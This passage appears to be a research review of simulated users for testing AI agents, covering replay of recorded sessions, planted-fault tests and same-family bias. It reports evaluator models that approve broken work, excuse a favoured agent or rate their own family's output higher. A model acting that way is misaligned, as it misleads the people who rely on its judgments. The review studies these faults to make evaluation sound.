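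On a benchmark made from real conversations, the assistant trained with the role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. This rose to 61.3% when Suh and colleagues gave the role-playing user real opening messages and varied personas, and to 68.4% when they instead used the user model trained on people's messages. That model's advantage was largest in creative writing and was not significant in mathematics and coding.

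The two results are consistent if a simulated user's realism matters less when its job is to supply facts. In the image task, the simulated user supplies facts about a photograph, and the reward counts recovered details. In creative writing, the assistant has to learn how a person reacts to a draft, and a role-playing model reacts too predictably. However, the studies differ in many other ways, and training CollabLLM with a role-playing user improved its results with real writers.

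### Models trained to act as users

The user model in Suh and colleagues' study follows UserLM's method. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained to be helpful assistants simulate users poorly, and that the problem gets worse as the assistants improve. They trained UserLM to produce the user's side of a conversation. When UserLM played the user in coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

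An agent will also fail if the simulated user forgets the task, so a harder test isn't necessarily more realistic. On τ-bench, UserLM-8B had an index of only 62.0. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it gave 4.8 identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Agents succeeded less often with all four specialized user models in the Sim2Real study than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions. Such models may be more useful for open conversation, which is closer to their training data, than for playing a customer with a detailed goal card.

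### Reproducing where people fail

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tried to make simulated users lead agents to the same successes and failures as people do. Their system, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into a vector representing the person's style and behavior. It then turns the vector into written instructions, adds example messages from similar users, and gives both to a language model along with the task. CUE can also generate new vectors to simulate users nobody has recorded.

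CUE was tested on 483 of the human conversations from the Sim2Real study. A simulated user built from each conversation attempted the same task with the same agent. The table compares CUE with the same model without a persona. "Error" is the difference between the simulated users' overall success rate and people's, in percentage points. "Match" measures whether simulated users succeed and fail in the same conversations as people, and is the average of the F1 scores for successes and failures.

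| Model playing the user | Error, no persona | Error, CUE | Match, no persona | Match, CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

CUE improved the match with Gemini, made almost no difference with GPT and made the match worse with Llama. Even the best match is modest, since people succeeded in 61% of these conversations and a program that predicted success at random 61% of the time would score about 0.50. A perfect match isn't possible, because the agent doesn't always get the same result with the same person. CUE helped more with matching the type of failure. Where the agent was to blame with both the person and the simulated user, CUE raised the match from 0.16 to 0.24 with GPT and from 0.14 to 0.22 with Gemini.

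The other methods in the comparison show that making simulated users seem more human can make their outcomes less accurate. With GPT 5.4 Mini, a judge found users created with the PPol method hardest to tell from people, but these users missed people's success rate by 22 points. The plain model, which was much easier to recognize, missed it by 9. Conversely, in the Sim2Real study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's outcomes as closely as groups of people matched each other, although its overall index was only 60.3. Kantharuban and Mueller recommend measuring outcomes directly instead of inferring them from realism.

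### Testing the measures themselves

A measure of realism may also miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing measures gave lower scores to simulated users with planted faults. The ten faults included the wrong goal, missing constraints, stopping too early and favoring one agent.

Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten faults, and none detected the favoritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users instructed to approve broken work. Zhou and colleagues propose a set that detected all ten faults, but they designed it after seeing what the others missed, so it still needs to be tested on faults someone else chose.

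Neither τ-bench study shows whether simulated users rank several agents as people would, because *Lost in Simulation* used a single agent and people in the Sim2Real study interacted with only one. Zhou and colleagues did compare the rankings from six simulated users with a reference ranking. The simulated user whose ranking came closest was not the most faithful to real users, either as a group or individually. A builder who only needs to know which agent is better might therefore choose a different simulated user from someone studying how people behave. The Sim2Real researchers suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

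## Rebuilding intents from recorded sessions with real users

The people in the τ-bench studies worked from cards, and in most other benchmarks a researcher or a language model wrote the intent. In recorded sessions with AI agents, the user really wanted something and often said what was wrong with the result. Some benchmark builders now extract the intent from such a recording and give it to a simulated user, which pursues it with a new agent.

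Resending the recorded messages to a new agent doesn't work, because each message responds to what the first agent did. Luo and Gao (2026) point out in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* that a reply such as "yes" or "that one" can become incoherent when a new agent asks a different question. Likewise, if the sales manager told the first agent to take out the resellers and the new agent has already left them out, repeating the request makes no sense.

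### From a recording to a simulated user

Zhou and colleagues, whose study of planted faults came up in the previous section, build their simulated users in three steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation, the final files and anything the user uploaded. It writes a profile with the intended product, constraints, preferences, persona and stopping conditions.
2. A new agent starts in a fresh workspace and receives the user's original opening message and files.
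3. From then on, the simulated user sees the profile, the new conversation and the current files. After each of the agent's turns it gives feedback or stops, with a limit of 30 messages. Its instructions say to accept work only if there is evidence for the agent's claims.

In one recorded session, a gamer wanted a program that draws an aiming mark over a video game. The profile extracted from the session accurately describes someone with no coding background who reports problems briefly and wants to change settings without editing files. The real user complained that the mark's color was "just like not updating". Despite the accurate profile, the simulated user in a replay did part of the agent's work by telling it which function calls to fix in `presenter.py`.

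Luo and Gao evaluate agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Their replay is stricter, requiring the simulated user to express every original intent and add none. Tone, wording and order matter less than preserving the intents, because a fluent simulated user can still change the task and make an agent look better or worse than it is.

Luo and Gao's simulated user answers questions only from information extracted from the session and doesn't invent details the customer never gave. It raises the remaining intents one at a time, keeps the original phrasing where it still fits, and ends the conversation once the agent has addressed them all. Before using it, they require evidence that it preserves the intents and persona, writes comprehensible messages, and produces stable scores when the agent hasn't changed. They publish no figures for these checks, and they say their internal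 evidence doesn't show that it behaves like real customers.

If the simulated user follows the rule literally, it will also ask for things the agent has already done. This does little harm when a customer has a list of questions, but it could hide the advantage of a coding agent that anticipates requests.

### Coding sessions in SWE-Together

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 11,260 coding sessions that developers had made public and filtered them down to 109 tasks. A program first discarded sessions that had too little interaction, no code changes or no suitable public repository, or in which the person had written most of the final change. A language model then rejected work that depended on outside conditions, such as private credentials or a live service. Finally, an agent restored each repository to its earlier state and wrote tests, along with instructions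 for the simulated user.

The instructions list the developer's intents and the conditions that led to each follow-up message. After each of the new agent's turns, the simulated user can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, ask it to check something external, or stay silent. The simulated user stays silent by default, so it should complain only if the new agent gives it a reason to.

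The answer key is a list of weighted goals, which a language model writes before it sees any new agent's work. An agent passes if it meets goals worth at least 85% of the total weight. Only about 78% of the available solutions from the original sessions pass. One reason is that some goals concern the process, such as explaining a bug to the user, and a finished code change can't show whether the agent met them.

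Wu and colleagues also measure how much correction each agent needs:

user correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A nudge is a message that implies doubt without saying that anything is wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of runs with an average correction score of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% with a score of 2.17. Across seven models, those with higher pass rates tended to receive fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92). We would expect this if the simulated user speaks up when the work falls short.

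A separate score measures how well the simulated user preserves the original intents:

intent coverage = 0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision

Recall is the weighted share of the original requests that the simulated user expresses, and precision measures how well its messages stay within the original scope. The simulated user behaved fairly consistently across the seven agents, with coverage of 0.70 to 0.72 for six of them and 0.68 for GPT-5.5. But recall was only 0.71 to 0.74, so the simulated user left out more than a quarter of the original requests by weight, which would break Luo and Gao's rule. Some omissions may be reasonable because the agent had already done the work, but the score doesn't separate these from mistaken ones.

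### Extracting reasons instead of messages

If a new agent takes a very different path, the recorded messages may no longer apply, even with conditions attached. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) therefore extracts the reasons behind the messages. Its simulated user has a list of intents, the criteria for satisfying each one, and the conditions under which the real user raised or dropped it. For example, the user may want a bug fixed, provided the fix doesn't skip the failing test. After each turn, a language model checks the agent's work against the criteria and conditions and updates the list before the simulated user replies.

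To test this, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two versions of the same agent. They told one to repeat the actions the real user had objected to, and the other to avoid them. The second version should do better, since it gives the user less to correct. Their score combined the share of goals met with the number of messages the user had to send. With SWE-WhatIf, the second version won 66.3% of comparisons. With SWE-Together's simulated user, it won 55.6%, which was not significantly better than chance.

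A language model also labelled the simulated users' errors. In 96.1% of replays, SWE-Together's simulated user at least once let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in, while SWE-WhatIf's did so in 5.6%. Both broke Luo and Gao's rule against adding intents. In 52% of replays, SWE-WhatIf's simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested, and SWE-Together's did so in 45%. Kim and colleagues designed both the test and the winning method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

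They also asked 16 people to judge simulated users built from their own sessions. Participants marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. The study is small and the replays are short, but participants know better than any outside rater what they would have said.

### Planting faults in the simulated user

A recording doesn't contain the correct reply to a new agent, so a simulated user's replies are hard to check directly. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested the measures with planted faults. For each session they ran a control replay with the normal setup and a perturbed replay with one deliberate change. Both had the same opening message, files and assigned agent, but the conversations could then develop differently. A measure detected a fault if it scored the perturbed replays reliably lower, meaning that the 95% interval for the average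 drop lay above zero.

They adapted three existing sets of measures. The SimulatorArena measures compare, among other things, how the simulated and real users write and interact. The VISTA measures check whether the simulated user is consistent with the user's profile, knowledge and goal. The SWE-Together measures include the coverage and correction scores described above. In the table, a fault counts as detected if any measure in the set detected it.

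| Fault | Change to the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered goal | Pursues a different product | No | Yes | No |
| Dropped constraints | Has no hard requirements in its profile | No | No | Yes |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts | Yes | No | No |
| Early stop | Has about half as many turns as the real user | No | No | Yes |
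| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed style | Writes in a contrasting style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changed language | Switches language after the opening message | Yes | Yes | No |
| Debugging for the agent | Diagnoses problems and suggests fixes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Stays critical even when the work is good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
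| Favoritism | Excuses one agent's errors | No | No | No |
| Detected | | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Some of these detections are less useful than they look. SimulatorArena's writing score detected the approval of broken work, but its interaction rating went up. When Zhou and colleagues combined each set's measures into one score, the control replay beat the approving one in only 34% of pairs for SimulatorArena, 37% for VISTA and 29% for SWE-Together. A builder who kept only the highest-scoring conversations would therefore tend to keep those in which the simulated user accepted bad work.

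Favoritism is hard to detect because each conversation can look normal by itself, and the bias shows only when someone compares how the simulated user treats different agents. Zhou and colleagues told the simulated user which agent to favor, so their test doesn't show whether models favor related models without being told to. Uneven standards can also appear without any planted fault. In two normal replays, a simulated user asked for a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and banner. One agent delivered the image files and the other only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

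### Checking fidelity at three levels

Zhou and colleagues propose their own set of measures, with three levels:

- **Ranking of agents.** A language model labels the simulated user's reactions. Acceptance and stopping raise an agent's satisfaction score, while corrections and rejections lower it. The resulting ranking should match one based on real users' reactions.
- **Behavior across all sessions.** Simulated users as a group should act like real users as a group, much as in the Sim2Real comparison.
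- **Fidelity in each session.** The simulated user should keep the original goal, constraints and persona.

This set detected all ten faults, but Zhou and colleagues had chosen the faults themselves, partly from failures in their own replays. Some of the margins are small. Kendall's tau, the measure of ranking agreement, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Favoritism lowered it by 0.04. SimulatorArena's version fell by 0.03 and counted as a miss because its interval included zero.

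The ranking measure did better at separating biased groups of conversations from unbiased ones. When every conversation with the favored agent was biased, a cutoff that accepted 5% of biased groups also accepted 98% of unbiased groups, compared with 10% for the best earlier measure. When only a tenth of those conversations were biased, the ranking measure did little better than chance.

Faults in a single conversation were harder to find. With a cutoff that let through 5% of the faulty conversations, the best measure kept only 10% of the sound ones. A builder can therefore use the measures to detect a faulty simulated user, but not to reliably pick out individual bad conversations.

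Human raters who compared the two replays also struggled to identify the faulty one, with an accuracy of 56% when "unsure" answers counted as half right. This weakens one piece of evidence for SWE-Together, where four annotators mistook the simulated conversation for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance. A conversation can look real even when the simulated user has the wrong goal or standards.

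Zhou and colleagues then applied their set to six simulated users on 351 real sessions with 348 people. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the three level scores.

| Simulated user | Ranking | Group behavior | Individual sessions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
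| Extracted profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Extracted profile, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a trained user model | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

None of the six leads at every level. SimulatorArena had the highest ranking score, with a tau of 0.67 compared with 0.44 for the Sonnet 5 user, but its lead is less certain than it looks. If there were no ties among the nine agents, it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, four more than the Sonnet 5 user. The reference ranking also depends on the same language model that labelled the simulated users' reactions, so a systematic error in its labels could affect both.

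### What a recording leaves out

A recording contains only the wishes that the user had reason to express. Suppose the sales manager wanted resellers left out but never said so because the first agent happened to omit them. If a new agent includes them, a simulated manager built from the manager's messages has no reason to object.

Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by treating any outcome the user didn't object to as accepted, and they draw some of their criteria from such outcomes. But the user may have been unhappy without saying so, or may have fixed the result by hand outside the conversation. The extracted intent could also include a blue header that the manager never cared about, as can happen when a simulated user works from a finished artifact. Kim and colleagues add that their simulated user makes only requests that the real user made, even if the new agent's work would have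 prompted others. The recording may also end before the user got what they wanted.

The first agent's choices can enter the profile too. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a user asked for accurate speech models that could run on an ordinary processor. The agent chose faster-whisper and Kokoro-82M, and the extracted profile listed both as requirements. A new agent that picked better models could then lose credit for violating a constraint that the user never set.

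Extraction can also record dissatisfaction with the first agent as a lasting trait. A manager who had to correct the same list five times may look impossible to please, although a better agent would have satisfied them at once. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced this error, the correction score rose by about seven points per replay, and agreement with the reference ranking fell by 0.06. All the sets of measures detected it, but a milder version in a few profiles would be easier to miss. SWE-WhatIf's method partly addresses the problem by linking each complaint to the action that caused it. A user who objected to an early code commit should object again only if the new agent also commits too early.

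The profile also includes wishes that the user developed only during the session. One real user accepted a Colombian voice for a voice assistant, then asked for a Mexican one because of problems with the first. The simulated user asked for the Mexican voice straight away.

The choice of sessions also limits the method. SWE-Together keeps only work with a clear goal and a result that can be checked, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it covers little ambiguous, open-ended work. The type of session can also change which agent ranks first. When Kim and colleagues ranked five agents on 58 of the SWE-Together tasks, GPT-6 Sol came first on the 35 tasks in which no request depended on something that happened during the work, but fourth on the other 23. These groups are small, and each agent attempted each task only once, but a builder who discards sessions in which the user's requests changed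 along the way may find that a different agent ranks first.

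## When simulated user and agent come from the same model family

Zhou and colleagues had to instruct a simulated user to favor one agent, but a builder could introduce a milder bias by accident. Suppose a company compares agents from developers A and B on the customer list task, with another of A's models playing the sales manager. Only A's agent is then tested with a simulated user from its own family, meaning the same developer's line of models.

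Kinship could distort this comparison in three ways:

- If A's model also writes the manager's hidden wishes, it may choose the details that A's agent would assume anyway, such as ranking by revenue.
- A's agent may word its questions in a way that A's simulated user recognizes more easily, so it gets more of the hidden details.
- If the simulated manager also rates the list, it may prefer work that resembles its own.

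### Scores that change with the user

An agent's score often depends on which model plays the user, with spreads of 9 and 15.2 points reported in earlier sections. These spreads aren't evidence that sharing a model family affects the score, because simulated users also differ in ability, talkativeness and how well they follow instructions.

Agents tested with several simulated users have not done noticeably better with users from their own model family. In *Lost in Simulation*, the GPT-4o agent did worse with GPT-4o as the user (67.8%) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper reports that the agent's results varied less between runs with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and suggests that similar models may give more stable scores. With three runs per user, that difference in variation could easily be due to chance.

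*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench with three leading models, including GPT-5.5, as the simulated user. The agent's success rate stayed between 82.4% and 84.4%. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), a Gemini 3.7 Flash agent did about as well in a cooking simulation when GPT-6 Astra played the user as when Gemini 3.7 Flash did.

An agent may still do better with a simulated user from its own model family. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the GPT-5.5 agent earned its lowest reward with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, but that user also broke its instructions most often. Those violations could have lowered the reward enough to hide any benefit from the shared family.

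### Crossing agents with simulated users

To isolate the effect, a builder needs at least two agents and two simulated users, and has to run each agent with each user on the same tasks. The scores in this example are invented:

| Simulated user | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's relative | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| B's relative | 66 | 66 | 0 |

The interaction is the difference between the two leads:

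interaction = (70 − 62) − (66 − 66) = 8

Each agent scores 4 points higher with the simulated user from its own model family than with the other user. Sharing a family therefore shifts the gap between A and B by 8 points, if nothing else explains the pattern. This interaction would still be 8 points if the user from B's family were easier and added 5 points to both agents' scores, so the test can separate the effect of sharing a family from a user's general effect. Averaged over both users, A leads by 4 points. This average is a fairer comparison than the result with either user alone, because each agent is tested with one user from its own family and one from outside it.

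An interaction combines the chance errors of four scores, so it takes many conversations to measure. With 100 independent conversations per pairing, the standard error in this example would be about 9.5 points, which is larger than the effect. Reducing it to 4 points would take about 560 conversations per pairing.

With more than two families, a builder can fit a simple model to all the scores:

score = agent's effect + user's effect + k × same family

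"Same family" is 1 when the simulated user and the agent come from the same model family and 0 otherwise, and k is the average benefit of sharing a family. In the invented example, k is 4.

No published experiment appears to have tested agents from several developers with simulated users from each of those developers and reported the agents' success rates. The evidence for each of the three mechanisms comes from other kinds of study.

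### Guessing what a relative would plant

The closest evidence on shared guesses comes from models that write tests. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write source texts for translation and grade the results. Each model ranked itself first, contradicting the ranking its peers agreed on. Part of the bias came from the source texts, which had a style specific to the model that wrote them. More varied texts reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that models favor themselves on benchmarks they write, and attributes this to several causes.

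This evidence is indirect because it concerns text in a familiar style, not hidden preferences that an agent can guess. A direct test would have a model from each family fill in the missing details of the same vague requests. An agent from each family would then attempt the tasks without a user to ask. If each agent matched the details from its own family's model more often than those from the other family's, the likely reason would be that models in the same family make similar guesses.

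An agent could also be at a disadvantage if it comes from the same family as the model that removes details from the request. In LHAW, Gemini 3 Flash prioritized removing details it considered hard to guess. If other Gemini models make the same guesses, the removed details tended to be hard for them too, while agents from other families might find some of them easier.

### Questions between similar models

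*CORE* (2025) reports that models use a less varied vocabulary when they talk to copies of themselves than when they talk to different models. A narrower vocabulary might help a simulated user match a question to a hidden detail, but using the same words doesn't prove that the models understand each other better.

A study of the card game Hanabi suggests that models may understand models from other families almost as well as those from their own. Hanabi players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their teammates. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of only Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini scored 11.3. Teams that combined one Grok player with one or more o4-mini players generally scored in between. If models understood hints from their own family much better, the mixed teams should have scored below that range. The researchers call this evidence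 preliminary, and giving hints in a game is only loosely similar to asking a user questions.

*AgentClinic* (2024) comes closer to the crossed design. One language model plays a doctor who questions a patient, played by another, and then makes a diagnosis. The table shows how often the diagnosis was correct:

| Patient | GPT-4 doctor | GPT-3.5 doctor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 37% |

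The GPT-4 doctor's lead is 14 points with the GPT-4 patient and 11 with the GPT-3.5 patient, an interaction of 3 points. The researchers suspect that communication between different models is harder, but distinguishing an interaction this small from chance would take roughly 4,000 cases per pairing. Both models come from OpenAI, so the experiment compares pairings of the same model with pairings of closely related models, and it provides little evidence about unrelated ones.

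A later experiment in the same clinic suggests the opposite. *Towards Next-Generation Medical Agent* (2024) reports the highest accuracy when OpenAI's o1 played the doctor and GPT-4 played the other roles, and lower accuracy when o1 played every role.

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of τ-bench, did cross models from two developers. They measured the user's errors instead of the agent's success. A GPT-5.6 judge, unrelated to either family, looked for user errors serious enough to affect the result:

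| Simulated user | Conversations with serious user errors, GLM-5.2 agent | Conversations with serious user errors, Qwen3.5 397B agent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 23.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 50.0% | 45.6% |

GLM-5.2 was the more reliable user by 26.1 points when it was also the agent and by 23.5 points when Qwen was the agent. This 2.6-point interaction slightly favors pairing a model with itself, but the choice of user has about ten times the effect. Yano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.2 shows no bias toward its own model, which is reasonable for user errors. However, a user can follow its instructions equally well with two agents and still be easier for one of them to understand.

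### Judging a relative's work

The evidence is strongest for models that act as judges. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues helped establish that language models tend to favor their own text. A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased, so later studies have tried to account for quality.

*Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave their own answers higher scores after this adjustment. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

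*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, applies the crossed design to judges. It analyzes 7,489 verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The analysis adjusts for each judge's strictness and each model's response quality, much as the formula above adjusts for the agent and the user. After these adjustments, judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family.

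A shared developer may not be the best measure of how closely two models are related. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), earlier work found that judges also favor models that function similarly to themselves. A simulated user could therefore favor an agent from another developer if, for example, both had been trained on the same model's outputs.

These studies concern judges that read finished answers, so they offer only indirect evidence about simulated users. Instructions to want something specific could weaken a simulated user's general preferences. The risk is greatest in a design like π-Bench, where the simulated user also decides whether the work meets its hidden requirements. When a program compares the work with an answer key, this kind of bias can't affect the score.

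### One model in several roles

Benchmark builders often use the same model to write the task variants, play the user and grade the agent's work. Xu and colleagues found that the biases from writing and grading added to each other, so a benchmark that combines these roles could favor an agent from the same model family more than it would if the model filled only one role.

In J-tau, GLM-5.2 plays the user and was also the only model that checked whether the tasks could be solved. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that this check may reflect GLM-5.2's biases. GLM-5.2 also scored highest among open-weight agents in two of the three domains. It may just be a strong agent, but the result would be more convincing with a different checker and simulated user.

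Jain and Sandhu left Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 out of their comparison of simulated users because the grading criteria were based partly on conversations or outputs from both models. This removed the most obvious conflict, but Opus still graded Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A builder who replaces the writer, user and grader all at once can't tell which one changed the ranking, so replacing one at a time is more informative. The builder could test the simulated user with intents written by people and scores from a program, then test the grader by having several judges score the same finished work.

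### Interactions without kinship

Even a large interaction may have nothing to do with kinship. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, tested four agents on τ²-Bench with three Claude models as the user. None of the agents was a Claude model. On the retail tasks, two of them scored as follows:

| Simulated user | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.4% | 57.0% | 11.4 |
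| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% | 74.8% | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.7% | 80.7% | −5.0 |

Changing the simulated user from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5 shifts the comparison by 16.4 points, twice as much as in the invented example. This is the largest shift in Chang and colleagues' results, but it shows how much can change even when no agent in the test comes from the simulated user's model family. The simulated users' abilities may be part of the reason. All four agents did best with Sonnet 5, and a clearer or more capable user may help most when an agent is poor at getting information.

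If a developer trains its agents with its own models as simulated users, a crossed test alone can't separate the effect of practice from that of similarity between the models. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3.5 4B, one with gpt-oss-20b as the user and the other with gpt-oss-120b. After four rounds of training, each copy did better than the other with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, an interaction of 12.7 points. The size of this effect is uncertain because the test used only 34 tasks and one training run per copy.

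Data contamination is harder to detect when both models come from one family, because they may share training data that includes the benchmark. A simulated user that has seen the expected solution might hint at it, and an agent that has seen the same solution might recognize the hint. The pair would then score unusually well. *Lost in Simulation* says it is hard to tell whether the higher scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the user come from ability or contamination.

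New, unpublished tasks reduce this problem. Including several unrelated simulated users of similar ability also helps, because it shows how large the interactions between user and agent are when the two don't share a model family.

### Repeating results with other families

When a full crossed test is too expensive, researchers can at least check whether a finding holds with other models. Phan and colleagues did this for MIMESIS, a user model they trained on human conversations. They also taught it 13 realistic behaviors, such as judging work by a standard the user never mentioned. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, and tested both with nine other simulated users.

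The agent trained with MIMESIS did better than the one trained with GPT-5.5 with all nine simulated users, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. When GPT-5.6 played the user, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 was 4.3 points behind, more than its average deficit of 3.4, which suggests that similarity between the training user and the test user did not help much. However, GPT-5.5 also supplied rewards when MIMESIS was trained, so neither agent's training was independent of it.

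In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) repeated their results with another model family for a different reason. They studied simulated users trained on recorded conversations labelled afterwards, for example as ending in a purchase. These labels, like the extracted profiles in the previous section, depend partly on what the recorded agent did.

In their example, customers buy one product 80% of the time when the agent recommends it, and another 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A new agent that always recommends the better product should succeed 80% of the time, but the simulated customer still buys 50% of the time.

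Tennenholtz and colleagues ran their main experiments with Gemini models, then repeated some of them with Qwen3. The Qwen3 results suggest that the problem isn't specific to Gemini. But the simulated users and the annotators were both Qwen3 models, so the replication didn't test what happens when the two come from different families.

Tennenholtz and colleagues used a Gemini judge to score how well users matched their assigned cognitive profiles. Prompted simulated users scored 0.90 and real users only 0.72, which they interpret as a sign that the simulated users follow their profiles too rigidly. To test whether Gemini was favoring outputs from its own model family, they repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6, which comes from a different one. The gap widened, with scores of 0.86 and 0.58, so self-preference is unlikely to explain the result.

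## When the user's intent takes shape during the work

A planted intent contains an answer to every question the experimenter thought of, but a real user's intent may still be unformed. An experimenter who plants "leave out resellers" gives the simulated sales manager a preference that a real manager might form only later, or never.

### Preferences that people form while answering

The way someone asks about a preference can change the answer. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review article, Slovic argues that people often have no ready-made preference to report, so they construct one while answering.

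Much of the evidence comes from gambles. In one study, participants at a Las Vegas casino compared pairs of bets like these:

- 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24
- 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5

Both bets pay 9 chips on average, and participants chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the one with the 79-chip prize higher about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the other bet, 87% did so. Slovic explains that a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. In a later study, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money.

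A simulated user with a planted ranking would rank the bets the same way both times. Many real users would rank them differently each time, and the experimenter has no obvious reason to plant one of those rankings rather than the other.

Design researchers have observed people changing the task itself. In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) gave nine experienced industrial designers two and a half hours to design a litter system for a Dutch train. The experimenter had prepared sheets of information and handed one over only when a designer asked about its topic, much like a simulated user with a disclosure rule. One designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, then learned that the train's toilets already emptied onto the rails. This shocked him so much that he decided to fix the toilets as well. His design received the highest score for creativity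 and the second-highest overall.

Dorst and Cross conclude that designers develop the problem and the solution together, a process known as co-evolution. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that episodes of co-evolution also occur regularly in design teams. However, according to *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, a review of this research, the term covers several distinct concepts. Donald Schön's book *The Reflective Practitioner* is a common source for the related idea that people find out what they need by making and examining possible outcomes.

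The designers in the train study were also doing the work themselves, whereas a sales manager who delegates a list to an agent sees only the drafts. The manager's goal may therefore change less, or change mainly in response to what the agent shows.

### Tasks with fixed requirements

Many work tasks leave little room for the user's intent to take shape during the work. A payroll file must be in the format the payroll system reads, and a bug fix must stop the bug. People can also learn to be consistent. Slovic cites two studies that eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A manager who orders the same report every quarter, and hears complaints when it is wrong, probably knows quite well what it should contain.

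Users can also correct an agent repeatedly without changing their overall goal. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) describes one such type of user from recorded coding sessions, the "Expert Nitpicker", who makes precise corrections to how the agent carries out the task.

So planted intents suit some tasks well, but a single request can mix details that the user has settled with others that are still open. Each detail can be in one of three situations:

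| Situation | What a direct question does | Would two different agents lead the user to the same wish? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unspoken | Gets the answer | Yes |
| Discovered | Gets no useful answer until the user has seen or heard of suitable options | Yes, if both present those options |
| Constructed or reversed | May shape or change the answer | Not necessarily |

The sales manager may already know which quarter the list should cover but not say so. The manager may be unable to describe a good layout but recognize one on sight. Whether the manager comes to want a ranking by revenue or by profit, however, may depend on which one the agent suggests. In a transcript, this constructed preference can look the same as the discovered preference for a layout, because the manager says "yes, like that" in both cases.

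### A user who discovers preferences

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user whose intent takes shape during the work. The process starts from a finished story, article or drawing. A language model lists the specific requirements that the work meets, rewrites them in increasingly general terms and arranges the resulting intents in trees, with general ones above specific ones. On average, a work yields about 27 intents in five or six trees.

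Each intent is undiscovered, emerging or discovered. The simulated user can state only the discovered ones. It can hint at an emerging intent, but if an intent is undiscovered, it can say only that something isn't right. The agent's replies change these states in two ways:

- **Direct engagement.** If the agent names the intent in a question or suggestion, or produces a draft that satisfies it, the intent becomes discovered.
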